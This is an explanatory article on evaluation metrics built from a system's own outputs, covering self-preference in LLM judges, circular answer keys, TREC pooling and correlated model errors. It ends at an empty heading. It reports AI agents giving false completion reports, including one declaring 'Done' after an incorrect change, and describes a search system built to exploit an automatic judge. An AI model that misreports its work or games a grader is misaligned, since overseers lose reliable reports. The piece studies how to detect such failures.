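# Evaluation Metrics Derived from a System's Own Outputs, and the Role of Independent Ground Truth

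## What it means to score a system on its own outputs

An evaluation measures an AI system by running it on test cases, comparing the results with a standard and reporting a score. The test cases and their answers or checks form the *evaluation set*. The recorded right answer or verdict for one case is its *label*, and the labels together make up the answer key.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer or actual outcome for a case, and it must come from a process that the evaluated system does not influence. A tissue sample can confirm whether a scan showed a tumour. A bank's ledger can confirm whether an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) made a payment. Ground truth is often slow or expensive to obtain, so evaluators instead use a *proxy*, an easier measurement that they expect to correlate with the outcome they care about. A common proxy is the grade given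 by a *judge model*, a language model that marks the outputs of a model or agent.

*Consistency* is agreement among a system's own outputs, or between its outputs and its own verdicts. *Correctness* is agreement between an output and the ground truth. A system that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is consistent but incorrect. A *self-derived metric* uses test cases, labels, verdicts or success records that come wholly or partly from the system being scored. If that system or a closely related one supplies the standard, the evaluation is *circular*, and the score can rise because the system has become more consistent, even if it is no more correct.

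### Four routes into the score

An evaluator can use a system's own answers as the answer key. For example, an evaluator with 1,000 unlabelled questions might ask a model each question several times and record the most common answer as the right one. Programmers do something similar when they save a program's output and use it as the expected result in later tests.

A system can also favour itself by writing the questions, even if the answers come from elsewhere. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, all three translated the passages into English, and an unrelated automatic metric graded the translations. The researchers subtracted each model's average rank on the other two models' tests from its average rank on its own, so a negative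 number means favouritism. The results ranged from −0.09 to −0.24 of a place. One cause is that a model asked to write a passage together with its translation tends to avoid passages it cannot translate well. Another is that each model falls back on its own stock patterns, which it translates better than its rivals do.

The bias was larger when the same model wrote the passages and graded the translations, at −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT and −0.55 for Claude. When scores were averaged over four languages, each model ranked itself first. These figures compare each model with its peers, which are also biased, so they measure relative favouritism rather than distance from ground truth.

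A metric can also depend on a system's own outputs through grading, even when people wrote the questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes self-preference as a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This tendency is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may rate its own text higher because the text is better. The judge's scores alone cannot distinguish bias from a real difference in quality, so an independent assessment is needed.

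Lastly, an evaluator can count an agent's report of completion as success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." The tests did pass, but the report was wrong because the agent had created a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request it had to update tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project.

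*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) illustrates how large the gap can become. The researchers interfered with web tasks while agents worked on them, for instance by forging a response that confirmed a product return. Four of the six text-based agents ended 99–100% of the altered runs by declaring the task complete, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. Counting those declarations as successes would have given all four agents scores of nearly 100%. A failed run that the agent declares complete is called a false success, and a later section covers how to detect it. The researchers designed these conditions to be hard, so the failure rates do not carry over to ordinary use.

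### A worked example

Suppose a system answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions several times, and an evaluator uses its most common answer to each question as the answer key. A new run of the system matches the key on 900 questions, so it scores 90%. But the key is correct on only 700 questions, and the evaluator does not know this.

When the run's answer matches the key, both are right or both are wrong. When they differ, the run is wrong if the key is right, but if the key is wrong, the run may have the right answer or a different wrong one. The run's true accuracy therefore depends on how many of the 100 mismatches are on items where the key is wrong, and on how many of those the run answers correctly.

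| | On the 700 questions where the key is right | On the 300 questions where the key is wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 600 matches, 100 mismatches | 300 matches, all wrong | 600 |
| Best case | 700 matches | 200 matches, all wrong; 100 mismatches, all right | 800 |

So true accuracy lies between 60% and 80%, and the reported 90% is outside the range altogether.

The general rule is short. Write *m* for the share of questions on which run and key match, *k* for the accuracy of the key and *p* for the accuracy of the run. The two accuracies can differ only through questions on which the answers differ, so

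|*p* − *k*| ≤ 1 − *m*.

If the agreement score *m* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.7, the accuracy *p* is between 0.6 and 0.8. The agreement score determines the width of this interval, but its centre is *k*, which can only be found with ground truth. If *k* is unknown, 90% agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Comparisons between versions are also unreliable. If the next version matches the same key on 950 questions, its accuracy is between 65% and 75%. The score has risen by five points, but the real change could be anything from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 15. A system that answered all 1,000 questions correctly would match the key on only 700 and score 70%, well below the system that wrote the key.

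### Medicine and software testing met the problem earlier

Medical researchers judge a diagnostic test, called the index test, against a reference or "gold standard" used to decide who has the disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients who test negative. If the index test is part of the reference standard, the study has *incorporation bias*. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that this bias raises both sensitivity and specificity. One of their examples is a study of how well the blood protein troponin T predicts major cardiac events, in which one of those events, a heart attack, was defined by raised troponin T.

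The loop is often less obvious than that. In another study that Kohn and colleagues discuss, two cardiologists who had seen patients' chest X-rays decided from their records who had acute heart failure. An enlarged heart on the X-ray turned out to be the best clinical predictor, but this showed only that heart size had weighed heavily in the cardiologists' decision. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as early as 1978 that a test can look falsely effective unless doctors interpret it and establish the diagnosis independently.

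Medical AI has a similar problem. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the label was a person's reading of the same image the system received, and in one more, the source of the label could not be determined. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with readers of the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study that compared it with three-dimensional scans, which specialists had read without seeing the system's results. The two studies also differed in size, design and patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap.

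What reported sensitivity might mean in such a design is a matter of arithmetic. Let *r* be the sensitivity the system reports against the human label, *s* its specificity against that label, and *h* the sensitivity of the human reader against the disease itself. If the system behaves as the labels do, its sensitivity to the disease is

*rh* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*).

The left term covers lesions that both the reader and the system flagged. The right term covers lesions that the reader missed and the system flagged by accident. Alkhattab and Bokhary take *h* = 0.27, the figure for a single digital X-ray checked against tissue from cadavers. With *r* = 0.90 and *s* = 0.98, the result is about 0.26. This is a scenario rather than a correction, since a real system might detect features in the image that readers overlook.

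The reader and the system looked at the same picture, so neither could see what it did not show. This is not strictly incorporation bias, because the review found no study in which the system's output fed into the human label. Hiding the system's output from the reader would not reveal what the picture left out. Similarly, a judge model that shares training data with the model it grades may make the same mistakes as that model, even if the evaluator removes every name from the answers.

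Software testers call this difficulty the *oracle problem*. A test oracle is whatever decides if a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical and reliable one. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. They define ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and grade real oracles against it. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. An oracle copied from a program's current behaviour can reveal that a later edit changed that behaviour, but it cannot reveal an existing bug, because it accepts the faulty output. It would also reject the correct output once somebody fixed the bug.

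Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. If a programmer forgot this rule, a test built from the current code would record "leap year" as the expected result for 1900, and the faulty function would pass. Asking a language model for several versions of the function and taking the majority result helps only if most versions include the rule, and versions from one model may well all omit it.

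Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies and sorted them by where a verdict gets its authority, meaning what someone would cite to defend it. Knowing that a judge model produced a verdict does not identify that authority, because the verdict may rest on a written specification, on a person's criteria or only on what the model absorbed in training. It seems right to ask where the authority comes from in any evaluation, whether or not it uses a language model.

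### Goodhart's law and the effect of optimisation

People often cite Goodhart's law here. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. In a paper for a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to the law. In *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry from decades later, Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a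 good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Circularity is a different fault from the one Goodhart's law describes. In the worked example, the evaluator built a key, ran the system once and got a misleading number without anyone tuning anything. Optimisation makes the problem worse. If a developer picks among twenty versions by their agreement with the key, the winner will be the one that best reproduces the key, including its 300 errors. A version that agrees with the key on every item is exactly 70% accurate. Training a model on its own majority answers, discussed in the section on agreement, optimises for this kind of agreement directly.

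The harm from selecting for high scores depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, *M* = *G* + *ξ*. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is weak. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the highest scores. The highest scores then come mostly from very large errors in the measure, and choosing the top scorer can be worse than choosing a middling one.

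*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal. In the *regressional* form, the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. The *causal* form arises when proxy and goal share a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that if informative answers tend to be longer, selecting for length makes answers longer without making them better. In the *adversarial* form, the system under selection manipulates the proxy.

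None of the four requires circularity. Height is a bad sole criterion for choosing players, even though players don't control how it is measured. An answer key from independent experts removes the circularity in the worked example, but developers can also tune the system to that key until the score reflects little except the tuning.

### Why people use self-derived metrics anyway

People score systems on their own outputs mostly because independent ground truth is slow or expensive to produce, or doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues note that models reach the top of new leaderboards within months, while a test set made by people takes time and money, and may not be feasible for languages with little labelled data. A model can write and mark a test on demand. Software testers face a similar problem. Barr and colleagues observe that most have no formal specification to check against, so a person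 must inspect the program's behaviour case by case.

Just over half of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed use methods that produce verdicts without a specification. These methods have the advantage of working on undocumented code, but they leave less to check a verdict against when someone disputes it.

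## Tracing where the questions, labels and verdicts come from

Every score depends on at least four things: the inputs the system received, the labels, the verdicts on its outputs, and the choice of which cases to keep in the evaluation set. A *provenance audit* lists who or what produced each one. For each one, the auditor also asks whether the score could rise if the system became more consistent but no more correct. The audit should treat every number in a report separately, because two numbers from the same evaluation often have different origins.

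It can help to imagine replacing the system with a recording of its earlier answers, which never varies and is exactly as correct as the run it came from. If the recording would score higher than the live system, part of the scoring standard comes from the system's own outputs.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers staff questions by searching the company's documents. To test it, a team takes 500 answers the assistant gave last month. The assistant's own language model writes a question to fit each answer, and the team records the document cited in that answer as the correct one to find. The team then puts the questions to the assistant. A case counts as a success if the assistant cites the recorded document and the same language model accepts the new answer. The team drops the questions that the model marks as unclear and reports a 96% success rate.

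| Ingredient | Who or what produced it | Could the score rise with no gain in correctness? | A better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Staff | No, unless the assistant also drafts documents | None needed |
| Selection of cases | The assistant, which had to answer a question before it could enter the test, and the model, which removed unclear ones | Yes. If the assistant gives up on more hard questions, the next test gets easier | A random sample of everything staff asked |
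| Questions | The assistant's model, working from the assistant's answers | Yes. The wording echoes passages the assistant has already found | The words staff used |
| Labels | The assistant's citations | Yes. Citing the same outdated policy every time earns full marks | People who know the documents and search without the assistant |
| Verdicts | The assistant's model | Yes. A model that misreads a passage may accept an answer with the same misreading | People, or a judge model that someone has checked against people |

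Fixing one row can leave a fault in another. Say an employee asked about travel insurance, and the assistant wrongly returned the hotel policy and quoted the nightly limit. The model turns that answer into the question "What is the nightly limit for hotels?", for which the hotel policy is the right document. An expert who checked the label would approve it, but the test would miss the original failure because it no longer has a question about travel insurance. If the assistant instead cites an outdated policy on parental leave, the generated question is still about parental leave, and an expert would catch the bad label. So the team needs both the experts and the original questions, including those the assistant couldn't answer.

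### Models that write and grade their own tests

The team might reply that a model can write fair questions if told to vary them. Xu and colleagues told their three translation models to do this. Each model wrote 200 source texts per language direction, from prompts that set the topic, style and length, and then graded all three models' translations.

For model *i*, they define self-bias as

bias(*i*) = *θ*(*i*, *i*) − the average of *θ*(*i*, *o*) over the other models *o*,

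where *θ*(*i*, *o*) is the average rank of model *i* on the test that model *o* wrote and graded, and 1 is the best rank. These are the ranks, averaged over four languages translated into English:

| Model being tested | On Gemini's test | On GPT's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

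Claude scores 1.12 on its own test and an average of 1.67 on its rivals' tests, so its self-bias is −0.55. It came first on its own test and last on both rivals' tests. Someone choosing a translation model would get a different winner from each of the three tests.

The formula can exaggerate the bias because the two peer models that supply the baseline also favour themselves, so the sign of the bias is more trustworthy than its size. For example, if every model's test raised that model by *d* places and lowered each rival by *d*/2, the formula would give −1.5*d*, which is 1.5 times the size of the real favour.

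Xu and colleagues also tested the two roles separately. When the models wrote the test and an unrelated metric did the grading, the biases were the −0.09 to −0.24 given earlier. When the models instead graded translations of texts that people had written, the bias was larger for all three, at −0.30 for Gemini, −0.44 for GPT and −0.30 for Claude. These figures are not a precise breakdown, because the source texts were different and the separate biases don't add up to the combined ones (GPT's bias was only −0.29 when it did both jobs).

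Much of the test-writing bias seems to come from the models' weak command of the language they write in. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's repeated the same phrase over and over. When Gemini translated its own repetitive texts, it removed the repetition somewhat more often than the other models did. When the models wrote in English and translated into other languages, the self-bias stayed within 0.15 of zero and had no consistent direction.

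More varied source texts are a partial remedy, because they address bias from the questions but not from the verdicts. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 least similar to one another and the 50 most similar. When the unrelated metric did the grading, the bias was −0.17 on Gemini's varied texts and −0.24 on its repetitive ones. For GPT the figures were −0.20 and −0.30, and for Claude +0.05 and −0.21. But when each model also did the grading, using varied texts only reduced Claude's bias from −0.69 to −0.60 and hardly changed GPT's.

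In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared model-written tests with tests that people had written and labelled, which gave them a firmer baseline. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models, to adjust for differences in difficulty, then subtracted the result on the human test from the result on the model's own test. Self-bias across seven models averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With the average mathematics bias, a model that equals its peers on the human test would look about 10% better than them on its own test.

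To find the causes, they changed one ingredient at a time:

| What came from the model | Self-bias in mathematics | Self-bias in language understanding | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels, on questions people wrote | 0.092 | 0.055 | 67–80% |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 | 11–18% |
| The wording, on questions people wrote | 0.021 | 0.006 | 9–15% |

Wrong labels cause most of the bias, because a model tends to make the same mistake when it writes the answer key and when it takes the test. The shares are rough, since the three effects add up to more than the whole bias and an OpenAI model, o3-mini, was used in place of the human annotators for the middle row. The human baseline is also flawed, because some of the seven models had apparently been trained on the human tests. This inflated their scores on those tests and made the model-written tests in general seem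 to underrate them.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Graders in the translation experiments compared each translation directly with its source, without an answer key, so wrong labels could not have affected the results. When an evaluation does have a key, the label row is the first to check.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to mix tests from several models, which reword one another's questions and correct one another's labels. This raised the average correlation with the human tests from 0.655 to 0.833. Mixing helps with errors peculiar to one model, but it would not remove an error that all the models share.

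### Pooling: when the systems choose the cases

Even when people supply every verdict, the systems being evaluated can still influence the score by determining which cases those people see. The best-studied example comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a US government programme that has compared search systems since the early 1990s.

A test collection for search consists of documents, topics (statements of what someone wants to find) and *relevance judgments*, which record the documents that a search on each topic should return. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains that in the earliest collections, a person judged every document for every topic. This is practical only for small collections, so TREC introduced *pooling*. The organisers take the top-ranked documents from each participating system, say the first 100, merge them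 into a pool, and have people judge only those. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant.

Even this is a lot of work. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) cites one TREC task with 50 topics, in which 129 systems produced a pool of more than 86,000 documents. Judging them took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000.

An old collection can underrate a new system. Suppose the new system returns ten documents and six are useful, but no earlier system had found two of those six. Nobody has judged those two, so the new system gets credit for only four. If it had contributed to the original pool, the same list would have earned six. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) calls a collection *fair* if it gives unbiased scores to the systems that built the pool, and *reusable*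 if it also does so for systems that did not.

The worry proved mostly unfounded for the early collections. A summary from TREC reports that studies by Harman and Zobel found relevant documents that the pools had missed, but these were spread fairly evenly across systems, and the omissions did not disadvantage systems outside the pool. Zobel also found that this result depends on how varied the contributing systems are and how far down their lists the judges go. A pool of fixed size covers a shrinking share of the documents as collections grow. *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections*, by Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, showed that pools can then become biased towards documents containing words from the topic's title.

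Newer kinds of search system can bring the problem back. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) tested this by leaving out one family of systems at a time and treating the documents that only that family had found as not relevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order across four datasets (ten, eight, one and none). Judging the new documents whenever a new system arrived removed all 19 errors. A language model did the judging, though, so fixing the problem in the selection row still leaves a question in the verdict row.

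### When the judge is also a search system

Judging tens of thousands of documents is expensive, so search researchers have tried using language models to do it. Faggioli and colleagues saw a risk of circularity. A program that can judge whether documents are relevant can also rank them, and if the same model does both, its score will be inflated and may even be perfect. They considered two replies. First, the judge may need too much computation to run inside a search engine, but a developer can still use it to re-order the last few results. Second, the judge may have extra information that the search system lacks. But either people supply that information, in which case the evaluation still depends on them, or a program collects it, in which case a search system could collect it too.

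Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested this risk in practice. One track at TREC 2024 had relevance judgments from both people and UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o to grade how well a passage fits a query. Clarke's team entered a system built to exploit an automatic judge. It pooled the top 20 results from each of 15 ordinary searches, had GPT-4o grade them using a prompt published by Faggioli and colleagues, then had it compare the best ones in pairs to produce the final ranking. The system placed 5th of 75 entries by UMBRELA's judgments but 28th by the human ones, even though the team had used only a rough imitation of UMBRELA to build the ranking.

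A search system can legitimately use a judge to improve its results for users. Another entry from the same team used a language model to re-order the results of the track's standard system, which moved that system from 9th to 4th place when ranked by human judgments. The problem arises when evaluators use the same tool to score the system.

Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They re-ordered every entry's results by UMBRELA's grades and then scored the entries with those same grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 by human judgments. Among the top five systems, UMBRELA and the human judges put seven of the ten possible pairs in opposite orders. Some of that disagreement may arise simply because re-ordering every list by the same grades makes the systems more alike and harder to tell apart, but that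 would not explain why UMBRELA's scores were so high.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested re-rankers as judges of search systems. A *re-ranker* is a model that puts a first list of search results into a better order. Each of eight re-rankers from three families judged all eight, plus plain keyword search. The judges tended to give the highest scores to themselves and then to other members of their own family. For example, the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of a re-ranker called RankLLaMA each placed itself first and the other second.

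These judges matched the human assessors as well as UMBRELA or better in about 40–50% of comparisons, so a good average record doesn't rule out self-preference. The bias also affected how the judges rated other families. Two of the families rated each other second best and marked down the third, Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before deciding. In some cases they placed Rank1 close to plain keyword search, although the human assessors rated it well ahead.

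Meng and colleagues think the official scores, which rely on human judgments, probably underrate Rank1 too. Unjudged documents count as irrelevant, and people had judged only 71–88% of the documents in Rank1's top ten, compared with about 95% or more for the other two families. If the scores are too low, the circular judges and the old pool erred in the same direction, and their agreement about Rank1 is weak evidence of its quality.

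*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) finds a broader form of the same tendency, in which language-model judges favour search systems built on language models. The section on correcting a judge discusses the related question of whether judges also prefer text they wrote themselves.

### Why the whole field can look right while the top is wrong

There is a good deal of evidence on the other side. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of automatic relevance judgments from eight teams and compared them with human judgments in two ways. They measured agreement on individual labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They measured agreement on the order of whole systems with Kendall's tau, which (if there are no ties) is

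*τ* = 1 − 2 × (the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite orders).

Kappa was poor, ranging from 0.06 to 0.29, although tau was high, ranging from 0.83 to 0.95. For comparison, Faggioli and colleagues cite a tau of 0.90 from an experiment with two sets of human judges. When they re-judged an earlier TREC pool with GPT-3.5, the system ranked first by human judgments stayed first. Tau between UMBRELA and the human judges was also high on the 2024 track, at 0.89, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from this that automatic judgments could replace human ones.

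A judge can be wrong about many documents and still rank systems well, because each system's score is an average over many queries. Errors unrelated to which system returned a document tend to cancel out, and equal leniency toward all systems raises their scores together. Averaging doesn't remove errors that depend on the system, such as when a judge assesses relevance the same way one system does and so favors its results.

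Kendall's tau is also not very sensitive to the order of the top systems. With 75 systems there are 2,775 pairs, and only 190 of them lie within the top 20. A judge that ordered the top 20 at random and got every other pair right would reverse about 95 pairs, and its tau would be 0.93, higher than UMBRELA's. The entry that climbed from 28th to 5th had to overtake 23 others, which by itself lowers tau by less than 0.02. Balog and colleagues make the general point that a large and varied set of systems raises the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones.

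Clarke and Dietz found that tau fell to 0.51 among the top 20 systems, which means UMBRELA and the human judges ordered about one pair in four differently. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best systems are close together and people had judged only 27 queries. Two groups of human judges might also disagree quite often about the same 20 systems, and Clarke and Dietz don't say how often they would. The entry that exploited the judge is stronger evidence, since its designers said in advance which way the error would go.

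Some automatic evaluations are more reliable among the top-ranked systems. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions, each tied to a source document, and scored long reports by how many of the questions they answered. The resulting ranking of systems agreed with the ranking from human-written questions with a tau of 0.734, and the agreement barely changed on a subset of high-priority systems. Tau was only 0.505 against fully manual judgments. They also report that tying questions to documents, together with using a different family of model, protected the method from an attempt to exploit it.

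Whether a language model's relevance judgments are usable can also depend on the metric. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, language models called too many documents relevant. Their judgments were usable for comparing systems on measures that depend on how high the relevant documents appear, but inadequate for comparing them on the share of the top ten that is relevant or the share of all relevant documents that reach the top ten.

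Even a correct verdict may rest on the wrong evidence. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) took a collection of Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted the relevant passages, and asked language models to do the same. The models often marked different passages, especially when only a small part of a long article was relevant. The paper concludes that such models can save human assessors a lot of work but cannot replace them.

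So an automatic judge may be good enough to discard the weaker half of a large group of systems, provided that none of them contains the judge or a closely related model. But developers mostly want to know whether their new version beats the best existing one, and high agreement across the whole group is little evidence that the judge can tell them.

### Does a second call or a tool make a verdict independent?

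Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that a language model's verdict gains no justification from added steps such as a second call that reviews the first or an "expert" tool for the agent to consult. They use *semantic laundering* to mean that a weakly supported statement passes through a trusted interface and is then treated as an observation, although no step has added a new observation or a validated rule of inference. One of their examples is a risk-assessment tool that only forwards the question to another language model. The agent's software records the reply as a tool result, just as it would record a sensor reading.

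They sort tools into observers, which report on the outside world (a sensor or a database query), computations, which derive results from observations (sorting or filtering), and generators, which produce new statements (a language model). Their theorem makes three assumptions about an agent's software:

1. It treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as the same kind of thing.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever sort of tool produced it.
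3. It lets model-written statements influence which claims it accepts.

Under these assumptions, a claim can be accepted based on a statement that came from the same kind of process as the claim. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is then unavoidable, however good the models are. Their proof is only a few lines long, and the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. They present it as a result about software design and do not measure how often circular justification leads to wrong answers.

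A little arithmetic shows how far the argument goes. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that a judge approves and *b* the share of incorrect answers that it approves. Then

odds that an approved answer is correct = odds before the check × *a*/*b*.

Suppose 70% of a system's answers are correct, and a second call to the same model approves 95% of the correct answers and 90% of the incorrect ones. An approved answer then has a 71% chance of being correct, barely higher than an unchecked one. A judge that approves 95% of the correct answers but only 20% of the incorrect ones would raise that chance to 92%.

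Romanchuk and Bondar are therefore right that approval provides no information when *a* equals *b*, however persuasive the accompanying explanation. They go too far when they say that neither a better model nor calibration can help, because a judge that rejects more of the wrong answers does add information. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why automatic judges rank whole sets of search systems much as people do. But the evaluator can measure *b* only by finding out which answers are wrong, and the judge cannot supply that information.

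Using a judge from a different company does not guarantee a low *b* either. Faggioli and colleagues point out that many language models learn from very similar web text, so their judgments may be highly correlated. Meng and colleagues found that the re-rankers they tested favoured some model families besides their own.

The three classes of tool also need more care than Romanchuk and Bondar give them. A database query counts as an observer, but if the agent itself wrote "refund sent" in the database, the query only returns the agent's statement. The auditor has to trace each verdict to whoever wrote the record the tool returned.

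## What agreement can show when there is no answer key

When a task has no independent labels, an evaluator can still measure how often a system's answers match one another or those of a second system. What this agreement shows about accuracy depends mostly on whether the answers tend to be wrong on the same cases.

### Two raters and no key

Suppose two equally accurate raters answer the same yes/no questions and agree on 90% of them. Call their accuracy *p*. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Both are then right on a share *p*² of the questions and both wrong on a share (1 − *p*)². They agree in either case, so

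*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.9.

The solutions are *p* = (1 ± √0.8)/2, which is about 95% or about 5%. There are two because the agreement rate stays the same if both raters reverse every answer. To rule out the lower one, the evaluator needs an outside reason to think the raters do better than a coin toss.

Without independence, much less follows. On the 10% of questions where the raters disagree, exactly one of them is right, and since they are equally accurate, each is wrong on half of those, or 5% of the total. On the other 90%, they are both right or both wrong. If *b* is the share of all questions on which both are wrong, then

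*p* = 0.95 − *b*,

and *b* can be anything from 0 to 0.9. So the accuracy can be anything from 5% to 95%.

It is possible to say more if the evaluator knows how strongly the errors are correlated. Let *φ* be the correlation, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors on exactly the same questions. The raters then disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *φ*) of the questions. At 90% agreement, and taking the solution no worse than chance, this gives:

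| Correlation between the raters' errors | Accuracy of each rater |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.65 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 50% |

A correlation above 0.8 would leave too little disagreement to match the agreement rate. The last row describes two raters who do no better than chance but nearly always give the same answer. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which row applies. That depends on *φ*, which can't be measured without finding out which answers are wrong.

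Adding a third rater means the evaluator no longer has to assume that the raters are equally accurate, but still has to assume that they are independent. If three raters are independent and all beat chance, their three pairwise agreement rates are enough to calculate each one's accuracy. If every pair agrees on 90% of questions, the calculation gives about 95% for each rater, even if they all learned the same mistakes from the same textbook.

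### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On average, pairs of models picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where random picks would match 13% of the time, and 60% of the time on Helm, where random picks would match a third of the time.

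Random picking is a weak baseline for shared errors. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two strangers taking the same exam would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. But the reason errors coincide doesn't matter when inferring accuracy from agreement.

Using models from different companies helps only a little. On Helm, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. A one-standard-deviation increase in just one model's accuracy added more than 5 points. So more accurate models make more similar errors, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

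They also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the key for scoring the others. As in the earlier example of a key with 300 errors, models more accurate than the judge scored too low, and less accurate ones scored too high, especially those from the judge's company.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Someone without an answer key could not have known which model was best, so the vote may still have been a reasonable choice. But they also could not have known that it was wrong on nearly one question in six.

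Averaging numerical answers has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. If the models' biases had been independent, pooling their answers should have reduced the bias by a factor of √15, about 3.9. On the main dataset, pooling didn't reduce it at all. A faulty answer key could produce this pattern, but removing the 5.5% of items with suspect labels changed the average error per item by only about 5%.

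*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that choosing a second model from another family did not help avoid shared errors. A judge based on Google's Gemma and the larger of two judges based on Alibaba's Qwen made more similar mistakes than the two Qwen judges did. The benefit depended on how differently the stages erred. The study measured this with *error consistency*, the extent to which two models err on the same cases beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Replacing the judge with a multi-stage system gained 10 points where the error consistency between judge and system was 0.34, but only 3 points where it was 0.65. That comparison covers only six set-ups. For two equally accurate yes/no raters, error consistency is the same as *φ* in the table above, so at 0.65 an agreement rate of 90% would mean an accuracy of 83%.

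Picking the strongest models can even be counterproductive. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the example of a question about the transport of material along nerve fibres. A group of models with an average accuracy of 81% answered it incorrectly because nearly all the GPT models in the group made the same mistake, while a more varied group averaging 72% answered it correctly. This is only one question, chosen as an illustration, but it shows why unanimous agreement among strong models can be weak evidence.

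### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

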